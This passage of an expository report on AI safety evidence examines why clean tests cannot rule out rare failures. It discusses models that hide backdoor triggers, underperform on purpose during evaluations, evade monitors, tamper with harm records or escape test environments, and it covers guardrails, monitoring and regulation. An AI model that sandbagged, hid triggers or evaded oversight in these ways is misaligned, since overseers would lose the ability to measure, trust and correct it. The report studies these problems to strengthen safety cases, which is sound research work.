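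The second claim also assumes that models will keep reasoning in readable text. Experimental designs let a model pass its internal activations between steps without turning them into words, which preserves more information but leaves the monitor nothing to read. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites press reports from September 2026 in which safety experts warned that the design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future agents harder to monitor. For such designs, Schulz suggests translating the hidden reasoning into text, but the safety case would then also depend on the translation.

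A model could also fail the evasion tests on purpose. Researchers have trained and prompted models to hide particular abilities during evaluations, and recent models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated. To keep its ability to evade the monitor, a model could hide that ability in every stage before reinforcement learning. Even during reinforcement learning, the last stage, it might avoid the actions that the training would reinforce. Schulz describes this as a potentially critical weakness of the whole approach until testers can reliably detect it.

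## Testing for rare failures: what clean results cannot show

Evidence about AI systems is often a count of tests and failures, whether testers are checking a chatbot's replies or helping a model evade a monitor. The best result a developer can get is zero failures.

### From zero failures to a failure rate

If a system fails in a share p of uses, and the tests are independent and representative of real use, the chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, a developer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3 in 10,000. To show with the same confidence that the signing key meets its objective of one in a billion, testers would have to make about 3 billion failed attempts to steal the key, and the result would cover only attackers who behave like the testers.

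Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the point in terms of what an observer should expect next. If someone with no prior opinion about a system has watched it work for a time t₀ without a failure, the probability that it will work for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that gets through a test without a failure has a 50% chance of surviving another period as long as the test. After 10,000 clean tests, its chance of getting through the next million uses without a failure is only about 1%. An observer who expects much better must have had good reasons to trust the system before the tests began.

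### A billion hours without a crash

A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini did not consider this excessive, because a system that only just met it would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in 30 years across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft. But an observer with no prior opinion can give a system even a 50% chance of running for a billion hours without failure only after it has already run that long without failing. Testing a single copy for that long would take about 114,000 years.

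Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used a requirement ten times as strict, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see one fail.

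Engineers had hoped to shorten such tests with a "reliability growth model", which extrapolates from the fall in a program's failure rate as programmers find and remove bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted one to a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% after programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

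Running two separately written programs side by side also helps less than it would if their failures were independent. In that case, two programs that each fail once in 100,000 uses would fail together only once in 10 billion. But some inputs are harder than others, so different programs tend to fail on the same ones. An AI model and a monitor trained on similar data may well fail on the same inputs for the same reason.

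A developer's track record adds little either. If all n systems built with a method have succeeded, and nothing else is known about the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next one will succeed at (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a company whose last ten models all proved safe, that is about 92%.

Testing has become much cheaper since 1993. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), where they accepted that computers could now simulate very long tests and denied ever having meant that one numerical limit applies to all systems. But with enough simulated tests, the main doubts become whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that judges the results is correct. A developer can send an AI model 3 billion prompts, but another program has to judge the replies. If that program wrongly flags one safe reply in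 a million, people will have 3,000 false alarms to check. If it always misses one kind of failure, no number of tests will reveal that kind.

### A trigger that the tests rarely contain

These calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, by Vishal Srivastava, calculates how wrong a tester can be when that assumption is false. Suppose a trigger appears in at most a share ε of test inputs but at least a share δ of inputs in real use. One model is safe. A second model gives the same replies unless the trigger is present, in which case it behaves badly. Each reply has a harm score from 0 to 1, and L is how much higher the second model's average harm is with the trigger than without it.

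The tester runs m random tests and estimates the average harm in real use. Whatever method the tester uses, the expected error for at least one of the two models is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

The proof has three steps:

1. In real use, the average harm of the two models differs by at least δL.
2. With a probability of at least (1 − ε)ᵐ, no test contains the trigger. The results are then the same for both models, so the tester can only guess which one is on trial.
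3. If both models are equally likely, half of these guesses are wrong, and a wrong guess puts the estimate at least δL/2 from the truth. The average error is therefore at least δL/4 in these cases.

The third step ignores any error that remains after a correct guess. Including that error doubles the limit, because any estimate is, on average, at least δL/2 from two values that are δL apart.

Suppose the trigger appears in one test in a million but in one real use in ten, and always makes the unsafe model cause the maximum harm (L = 1). The average harm in real use is then 0 for the safe model and 0.1 for the unsafe one.

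| Number of tests | Chance that no test contains the trigger | Minimum error from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90.5% | 0.0226 |
| 1 million | 36.8% | 0.0092 |
| 3 million | 5.0% | 0.0012 |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 0.000001 |

With 100,000 tests, a tester who reports zero harm after a clean record will usually be right about the safe model. But the unsafe model will also pass every test about nine times in ten, and the tester will then have missed a system that does harm in a tenth of its uses. By the same 3/n rule, the tester needs about 3 million tests for a 95% chance of encountering the trigger.

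Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with hardly any snow and then sold to someone in a snowy region. A tester who thinks of snow can add snowy tests, so the theorem matters most when nobody knows what triggers the failure.

### When testers choose their own inputs

Red-teamers do not test at random. They choose each prompt in the light of earlier replies, and Srivastava proves a separate limit for them. Suppose the unsafe model in effect assigns every possible input a random number between 0 and 1, and misbehaves when the number is below ε. However cleverly the tester chooses, each new input has a probability of only ε of being a trigger, so m attempts find one with a probability of at most mε. The minimum error is now

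(εL/4)(1 − mε).

For one trigger in a million and 100,000 tests, this is about 0.0000002, or 1/100,000 of the limit for random testing. The error is small because random triggers are, on average, as rare in real use as in the tests. A tester who found nothing and reported zero harm would typically be wrong by about one in a million.

A large gap between tests and real use therefore requires hidden information that lets someone, or something, supply triggers the tester cannot find. Srivastava constructs such a case from a trapdoor one-way function, a calculation f that is easy to carry out but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Every input has two parts, x and π, and the model misbehaves if f(π) = x. If each part is a random string of n bits, this happens with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so random tests practically never trigger it. An attacker with the secret key can calculate a matching π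 for any x, and so make every input they send a trigger. If such functions exist, no tester with realistic computing power can tell this model from a safe one by its replies.

The tester must also be unable to calculate f, because otherwise they could choose any π, calculate f(π) and submit the matching pair. But if f has to stay secret, a much simpler construction hides the misbehaviour just as well from a tester who sees only replies. The model can be made to misbehave only when the prompt contains a secret random 128-bit password.

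The hidden information could be a phrase that a saboteur trained the model to recognise, or a feature of real use that the testers failed to reproduce and the model learned to detect. A developer who relies on clean tests has to argue that neither exists, on grounds other than the tests, such as control over the training data.

### Looking inside the model

A tester with access to the model's internals can use a probe, a program that reads the model's internal activity and judges whether an input contains the trigger. If the probe recognises a share α₁ of triggers and correctly clears a share α₀ of other inputs, Srivastava defines its quality as γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1. To estimate the average harm to within r, with a probability η of missing that target, the developer needs this many inputs from real use and the same number from tests:

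m ≥ (18 / (γ²r²)) ln(12/η).

For a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, γ is 0.8. Estimating the harm with 95% confidence then takes about 62,000 inputs of each kind to get within 5 percentage points, and about 1.5 million to get within 1 point. The formula does not contain ε, so a trigger that is very rare in tests appears to be no obstacle.

To reach that conclusion, the developer needs a sample of inputs from real use, which may not exist before release. The developer must also know how accurate the probe is, which is hard to measure without examples of the trigger.

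The proof also has two flaws. It treats every sample as evidence about the harm that triggers cause, although few samples may contain a trigger. Its formula for correcting the probe's mistakes is also valid only in special cases, such as when exactly half of the inputs contain the trigger and the probe is equally accurate on inputs with and without it. If 10% of the inputs contain a trigger that always causes harm, and the probe is right 90% of the time, the estimate settles at about 1.2% instead of 10%, no matter how many samples the developer collects.

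A developer who has inputs from real use and can recognise harm in the replies does not need this method. Running the model on about 740 of those inputs and averaging the harm gives the same 5-point accuracy. A probe is more useful for choosing which inputs to examine more closely.

### Passing for a weaker model

A capable model could look safe by deliberately failing a test for a dangerous ability. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Ahmed Mahran describes models and evaluators by which inputs each can tell apart. If a model can distinguish everything a weaker model can, it can in principle work out what the weaker model would perceive and give exactly the same replies. No evaluator who sees only the replies, however perceptive, can then tell the two models apart.

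In Mahran's example, a judge evaluates worked solutions by looking only at the final answer. Each solution has either valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, so there are 20 possible solutions. In the test, the model receives a solution and must return one that looks the same to the judge.

- A model that reads both the reasoning and the answer can always return the right answer with valid reasoning, and it passes.
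- A model that reads only the answer passes with exactly the same replies.
- A model that mistakes an 8 for a 3 gives the same reply to both, so it fails on one of them.

Passing shows that a model can distinguish at least as much as the judge can, but not how much more. Suppose a second judge checks the reasoning too. A cooperative model can demonstrate that it reads the reasoning. A model that is hiding this ability can keep returning valid reasoning and fail on all ten flawed solutions, just as a model that cannot read the reasoning does, so the judges cannot tell whether the weakness is real.

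Treating failure as a sign of concealment would make matters worse, because with the original judge it would flag the honest model that mistakes an 8 for a 3 and always miss the model that hides its ability to read the reasoning.

Mahran concludes that a safety case which infers a model's inability from its behaviour alone must assume that the model cooperates. This affects many existing safety arguments because, as Schulz noted, developers have relied mainly on inability. The assumption may be reasonable for weak models but is hardest to defend for the capable models that most need a safety case.

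The theorem proves that a perfect imitation of a weaker model exists, but to produce it, a model must be able to compute it and must know how the weaker model behaves. The theorem also assumes that the model keeps no memory between tests. Mahran adds that results that look like a clumsy imitation don't prove concealment, because an honest model may be weak in unusual ways. Testers need to know what honest weakness looks like before they can interpret odd results.

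### Forecasting from near misses

These theorems concern the worst models that fit their assumptions, and trained models may be nothing like them. Srivastava acknowledges that the limits do not show that typical models hide triggers, and Mahran acknowledges that a model able to imitate a weaker one may never do so. If a model has no hidden trigger, its rare failures may be accompanied by near misses that testers can measure.

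Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use near misses to predict failures at a larger scale. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a one-in-a-million chance of complying. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, and testers can often calculate it from the model's token probabilities without waiting for a failure. The forecast has four steps:

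1. Calculate the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating them to the logarithm of how rare such scores are.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in real use.

For example, suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of about 10⁻⁸, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, so extending the line gives 10⁻² for the most dangerous prompt in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the most dangerous in 100,000.

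Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low. They extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. They also assumed that prompts in real use come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which would be false if an attacker adapted to the model.

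In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they picked to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

One reason forecasts can be too low is that the line describes only the kinds of prompt in the sample. In another of their experiments, unusually effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A sample of 44 prompts usually contained none, while the 891 prompts representing real use usually contained at least one. A rare trigger can therefore make a forecast too low even when the tests and real use have the same mix of inputs.

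### Making rare failures common enough to count

Testers can also produce rare failures deliberately and then calculate how rare they are. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that changes a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful replies to a particular prompt more often. The tester samples from the unsafe version, giving less weight to harmful replies that the original model is less likely to produce. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful reply.

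*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare failures using only the model's replies. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme replies, generates variations on them and repeats. If each round keeps the top tenth, and after three rounds 20% of the prompts cross the danger threshold, the estimated probability that a random prompt crosses it is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. The paper applies the method to excessively long and repetitive replies in twelve models, with as few as 200 evaluations.

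However, their prompts are strings of tokens generated from random numbers, and they warn that the results do not show how often a behaviour occurs in real use. They note that OpenAI's deployment simulations have the opposite weakness, using realistic conversations but becoming imprecise when a behaviour is very rare.

### Changing the model to learn more about it

Mahran's theorem about imitation applies to a fixed model when the evaluator sees only its replies, so testers can learn more by altering the model. Mahran discusses experiments in which Cameron Tice and colleagues added random noise to models' weights. The noise made models working at their true level steadily worse. When models were instructed to underperform, noise significantly improved their scores in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, probably because it disrupts the mechanism of underperformance before it destroys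 the ability.

Fine-tuning can also expose hidden abilities. Researchers trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, and further training on a few good examples often restored the hidden ability. In another experiment, which used a coding task and suppressed the ability in a different way, fine-tuning exposed the ability but prompting did not.

If noise or fine-tuning reveals an ability, the developer can no longer claim that the model lacks it. If neither does, the result is evidence of inability only to the extent that the method would have exposed a hidden ability. Developers can estimate how likely the method is to do so by trying it on models they have trained to hide abilities, although a model that hides an ability without being trained to may be harder to expose.

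Schwarzer and Niekum instead use fine-tuning to make a model's rare failures easier to forecast. Their training penalises the model when a forecast from a small sample misses the highest risks in a larger one. In a game where a small Qwen model had to keep a password secret, training reduced the average squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The highest probability of leaking the password fell by about 40 orders of magnitude.

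Without a safeguard, the same kind of training made the forecast more accurate but raised the model's highest leak probability from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that a model trained on a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. They checked for this by sampling longer replies from a larger, 4-billion-parameter model. The original model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 samples, and the trained one in none. By the 3/n rule, that clean result is still consistent with a leak rate as high as about 1 in 2,700.

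### A limit on testing is no evidence for a proof

Tests cannot establish very low failure rates, but that does not by itself justify resting the safety case on a theorem instead. The 30-bit limit on the signing key still depends on its own assumptions, and the weakness of the test evidence does not make those assumptions more likely to hold.

The limits of testing can also weaken a proof, because developers often rely on tests to check its assumptions. The safety case for the signing key cited test results for the filter that enforces the 8 forms. If those results consist of 10,000 clean tests, the filter could still fail 3 times in 10,000, and a single unfiltered reply could contain the whole key. That failure rate is 300,000 times the objective of one in a billion.

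The developer could avoid relying on the tests by making the filter simple enough to verify completely. For instance, the server could send only a 3-bit number, which a separate device would turn into one of the 8 replies. This kind of redesign can't support a claim that a large model will never misbehave on any input. When neither tests nor proofs can support a requirement, Littlewood and Strigini see two honest choices. The developer can keep the system out of use, or those responsible can openly accept a less strict requirement as a decision about how much risk society will tolerate.

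## What researchers, developers and governments accept as evidence

Some AI researchers hope to build powerful systems in a way that makes safety proofs possible, to avoid having to choose between withholding a system and accepting more risk. Their critics doubt that a proof can ever cover what such a system does in the world. The first rules that companies and legislators have written on safety evidence rely mainly on tests, monitoring and review.

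### The case for proof

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made the boldest case for proving AI systems safe in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argued that an AI more capable than its testers may find attacks that none of them imagined, but it can't do something provably impossible, however intelligent it is. They expected AI to do most of the work of writing programs and proving them safe. People would not have to trust that AI, because a short, well-understood program can check a proof even if the proof was hard to find.

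The difficulty of finding proofs is a weaker objection than it was in 2023, because AI has become much better at mathematics. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that OpenAI's models have begun to resolve open mathematical problems.

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark, Omohundro and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposed a research programme called "guaranteed safe AI". Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, describe its three components:

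- A world model describes how actions lead to outcomes. It can consist of several competing theories, each with its own probability.
- A safety specification defines which outcomes are unacceptable.
- A verifier checks whether an action violates the specification according to the world model.

The safety case for the signing key has the same structure on a small scale. Its world model covers only what can leave the server, its specification is the one-in-a-billion limit, and its verifier is the counting proof. Whether the approach can work for an AI that acts freely in the world remains an open question.

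In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, a shorter article for general readers, Bengio describes tests as spot checks from which developers try to generalize about an AI. A guardrail could instead assess each action just before the AI takes it. Its estimates could also become more accurate with more computing power, so safety might improve as AI systems grow.

### A limit on the harm from each action

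The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose uses a set of theories about the world. Each theory predicts what the AI will observe and how likely each action is to cause harm. Every theory starts with a probability, called its prior, which the guardrail updates after each observation using Bayes' rule. To assess an action, it does the following:

1. It ranks the theories by their current probability.
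2. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.
3. It finds the highest probability of harm that any of the remaining theories predicts for the action.
4. It rejects the action if that probability is above a set limit.

Let w be the prior of the true theory and δ the chance of failure that the developer accepts. If α is smaller than δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

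P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory) among the theories kept,

for every action the AI ever considers.

The proof uses Ville's result about gamblers' fortunes, which also limited false alarms in the monitoring of weight theft. If the data come from the true theory, the reciprocal of that theory's probability does not grow on average, so the chance that the probability ever falls below δw is at most δ. The guardrail always keeps the true theory while its probability is above that level, because the combined probability in step 2 cannot exceed 1. The highest prediction among the theories kept is then at least as high as the true theory's.

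For example, suppose there are four theories with equal priors and the developer accepts a 5% chance of failure. Then δw is 0.0125, so α can be 0.01.

| Theory | Probability after the data | Predicted probability of harm | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% | Yes |
| B | 25% | 0.2% | Yes |
| C | 4.5% | 30% | Yes |
| D | 0.5% | 90% | No |

The weighted average of the four predictions is 1.9%, and the theorem's bound is 30%. Under a 5% limit, a guardrail that used the average would approve the action, but one that used the bound would reject it. A simpler bound in the same paper divides by δw and gives 108%, which is vacuous because it exceeds 100%.

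This is a bound on the attacker, because it limits what the AI's actions can do. Unlike the 3/n rule for clean tests, it doesn't require independent trials or a world that stays the same. It does depend on several other conditions:

- The true theory is in the set, and its prior is above zero.
- The developer knows a minimum for that prior, since otherwise nobody can choose a suitable α.
- Harm has a definition clear enough for every theory to give it a probability.
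- The guardrail calculates the probabilities correctly. In practice a trained model would have to estimate them, and Bengio and colleagues warn that the AI proposing the actions might learn to exploit its mistakes.

The guardrail was tested in a simple game in which an agent repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown rewards, and an "explosion" ended the game if a reward was too high. There were 1,024 theories with equal priors, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent was safe but earned little reward. When α was near 1, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the guardrail did roughly as well as one that averaged the theories' predictions.

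For larger values of α, the guardrail's estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm much more often than the theorem guaranteed. But this was mainly because the guardrail overestimated the danger of fairly safe actions. For actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion, the estimate was usually too low.

A limit on the risk of each action can also allow a large total risk. If 25 independent actions each have a 10% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is about 93%. An AI that takes a billion actions a year would need a limit of about 10⁻¹⁶ per action to keep the total risk below Buhl and colleagues' one in ten million. The chance of failure δ would also have to be far below 5%.

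Bengio and colleagues also consider an AI that tampers with the records of harm. While the records are accurate, a theory that predicts actual harm and one that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well. If α is small enough, the guardrail probably keeps both theories. It can then block the first attempt at tampering if the theory of actual harm counts tampering as harmful. After a successful attempt, the data would favour the theory that predicts recorded harm, which is the wrong one.

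### Can the model match the world?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs are about symbols. Engineers can therefore prove a lot about a computer program, which is made of symbols, but not about a human body or a city. To prove that an AI's actions will not start an epidemic, researchers would need an accurate model of biology and human behaviour, as well as detailed data about the present state of the world. Dickson expects guarantees about rough approximations over short periods at best. A proof about a physical device is also hard to pass on to a buyer, who has to inspect the device to know that the proof applies.

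Dickson also doubted that AI would help with formal verification soon enough. AI's progress in mathematics has weakened that objection, but a better prover doesn't supply the missing data about the world.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a 2026 note on the Bengio theorem, makes a related objection to the condition that the true theory is in the set. If it isn't, the theorem guarantees nothing. To check this condition for an AI that acts in many unfamiliar settings, a developer would have to verify that the AI's model of the world is adequate wherever harm could occur. The note calls this circular, since a developer who could do that would hardly need the guarantee.

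Bengio and colleagues point out that, for independent data, the probabilities would settle on the theories closest to the truth, measured by relative entropy. This partial fallback does not restore the bound, because a theory can predict everyday observations almost perfectly and still be wrong about a rare action that causes a catastrophe.

Both objections are strongest when the guarantee covers a large part of the world. The limit on the signing key requires a complete list of what an outsider can observe, but no theory of biology or human behaviour. Even a narrow model can be wrong, as the hacked detectors in quantum key distribution showed. This was part of the reason security agencies declined to rely on that proof. But engineers can inspect a server, restrict its outputs and search for channels missing from the list. The case for guaranteed safe AI is good for such components but much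 weaker for an AI's total effect on society.

### Theorems that need experiments

Researchers at AISI have tried to combine the two kinds of evidence. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Marie Buhl and colleagues, concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The company trains the agent through debate, in which two copies of a model argue about an answer and a judge rewards the more convincing one. The safety case makes four claims:

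1. The agent has become good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest during use.
4. The agent works in a setting that can tolerate some errors.

Theory supports the second claim. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei showed that, with perfect play, a debate lets a judge settle questions far too hard to solve alone. But real models do not play perfectly, and a dishonest debater may win with an argument whose flaw is too hard to find. Training experiments have to support the first and third claims, and the company has to justify the fourth from how it uses the agent.

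The fourth claim limits where such a case can apply. A few dishonest pieces may be tolerable from an agent that writes thousands of pieces of research, but one dishonest action is enough to leak the signing key. AISI has asked for information-theoretic work on monitoring, which would help by showing which kinds of dishonesty a monitor could detect at all.

### What safety engineers find missing

Engineers from older industries have a different complaint, which applies to both proofs and tests. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have adopted the safety case without the risk management that supports it. In industries such as aviation, engineers begin a safety case during design and update it until the system goes out of service. They list the hazards, decide how much risk is acceptable and record how each design choice reduces the risk. Without that process, a safety case can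 become "paper safety", a document used to justify a decision already made.

Feakins and colleagues criticize a published AI safety case for claiming that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks and citing evidence without an argument connecting it to the claim. They also object to dividing a safety case into separate parts for stages such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case requires gathering evidence about risks throughout development.

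A theorem added to a finished model would not answer this criticism. The 30-bit limit is more useful because it comes from a design decision to allow only 8 forms of reply. The developer can test that decision early and must review it whenever somebody wants to add a ninth form.

Independent checks are also rare in AI safety research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* describes a pilot study of ten papers, coded by one person. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks and four reported worst-case or adversarial results, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. With so few papers, the true share citing such a check could still be as high as about 28%. The paper also argues that standards of evidence should be stricter where failures would be more severe.

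### What developers require of themselves

In September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It acknowledged that each new level of capability makes full safety cases harder to write with the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary for a Chinese news site, describes the main requirements:

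- The documentation must cover training, containment and monitoring. Red-teaming of the containment must continue throughout.
- Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.
- Someone outside the training team writes a dissenting report that looks for gaps in the argument, and the team has to respond.
- Senior leaders review the case, and each of them can veto the run.
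- If a new problem could invalidate the case, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect.

The dissenting report is a way to look for what Bloomfield and Rushby call defeaters, such as a missing assumption in a proof or a gap in the tests. The guidelines also call for monitors that catch a high share of known types of misbehaviour. That share is a test result and doesn't cover unknown types. These requirements don't include a provable limit, although a developer could use one as evidence.

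Containment is the most promising place for an information-theoretic limit. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes several layers of protection, from isolated research environments to monitoring and blocking safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that, after its agents escaped from a tested environment in July, the company began to rewrite its main safety policy and introduced monitoring that adds about 20% computing overhead. A proven cap on the information that can leave an environment would hold even against attacks that testers had not anticipated, provided that the hardware or software enforcing it worked correctly.

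*All the lab's AI safety plans* compares Anthropic's 2025 policy with those of its competitors. That policy called for an "affirmative case" for certain highly capable models. The case had to identify the most relevant risks from misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic has also published risk reports since it introduced version 3 of the policy in February 2026. The policy allows a provable limit but does not require one. The closest example is Anthropic's restriction on outgoing data, but the company has not published a figure for it.

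Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. The evaluators' tasks, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, include verifying safety practices and reporting incidents. They could also check whether the real servers match the assumptions of a proof, which outsiders cannot do from a published theorem.

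The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. In the review, the company has to show how it has reduced the risks to a manageable level. This framework, too, permits a provable limit but does not require one.

### What governments require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to summarise their assessments when they release a new frontier model. The act defines a catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

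The act sets no maximum probability for such an incident, so a theorem would have no numerical target to meet. Developers choose their own thresholds and methods, so they may use a provable limit, but the act doesn't require one.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a framework to show how it complies with the Californian act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers risk assessment, security, incident response and advice from outside experts. OpenAI says its approach draws on standards such as ISO 42001, which concerns how an organisation manages AI. An organisation can meet that standard without proving anything about a model's behaviour.

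The European code comes closer to requiring a safety case. A developer that signs it must justify in detail why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including its safety margins, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would fail. The code does not require provable limits, but a developer could use a theorem in the justification and would then have to list foreseeable circumstances that would make the theorem's assumptions false.

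Britain has not gone as far. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed safety evidence before release among the gaps in regulation. Britain therefore does not require a provable limit, and it has no general duty to provide the test results that such a limit would supplement.

### Perplexity as a limit on capability

In an essay of 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on perplexity, an information-theoretic measure of how well a model predicts text. No company would cross a limit until it had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not specify the first threshold or how to pass the check.

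To measure perplexity, a developer gives the model text it has not seen and records the probability p that the model assigned to each next token. The average of ln(1/p) is the model's loss in nats, and perplexity is e raised to that power. According to the Rupture Brief, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own unpublished code (a perplexity of about 2.7), and OpenAI's models began resolving open mathematical problems when their loss on that code reached about 0.76 (a perplexity of about 2.1).

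Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published the company's loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But loss does not measure the effect of the reinforcement learning that follows. The table shows figures from Kaplan's post, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The last column is Anthropic's capability index.

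| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best but ranks third on the index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

Kaplan also objects that developers can shift the measured loss by changing the training data mix or the evaluation format, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so the values are not comparable.

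Other analysts have found the same weakness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores despite being released almost three years apart. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied reasoning models with downloadable weights. At a fixed perplexity, their capabilities grew about half as fast as those of the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that also held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could slow progress by at most about half.

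A measured loss, though expressed in nats, is an average over a sample of text rather than a worst-case bound, so it is weak evidence about a model's most dangerous reply. It also gives a lower limit on the model's ability, whereas a safety case needs an upper limit. A loss of 0.76, for example, shows that the model can predict that text at least this well, but not the most it can do.

No theorem could derive a limit on a model's abilities from a high loss alone. Suppose a developer takes a model with a loss of 0.76 and averages its probabilities with those of a guess that treats every token as equally likely. Each correct token keeps at least half of its original probability, so the loss rises by at most ln 2, or about 0.69, and could reach 1.45, which is worse than GPT-3.5. Yet anyone can undo the averaging exactly and recover the original model with all its abilities. An outside evaluator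 would probably notice this trick, but reinforcement learning has a similar effect without any intent to deceive, because it adds abilities that the model's loss before that training does not reflect.

Pachocki's proposal can be useful without a theorem, because companies can use a threshold to decide when to stop and check their safeguards even if it is only roughly related to danger. Kaplan would combine loss with measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. All of these are test results too, and a model that hides an ability could distort some of them.

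## Combining a proof that may not apply with tests that may miss

Existing rules let a developer submit both a theorem and test results but do not explain how to weigh them together. The theorem may depend on a false assumption, and the tests may miss a failure. Probability theory gives a simple limit on the total risk, and researchers who assess safety-critical software have refined it in several ways.

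### The basic rule

Let p be the probability that all the proof's assumptions hold. If they do, the system fails with a probability of at most b, the proved bound. If they do not, suppose that other evidence limits the probability of failure to u. The total is a weighted average of the two cases, so

P(failure) ≤ pb + (1 − p)u.

Suppose reviewers are 95% sure of the assumptions, the proof limits failures to one in a million uses, and the system has passed 1,000 tests. By the 3/n rule for clean tests, u is about 0.003. The limit is then

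0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.003 ≈ 0.00015.

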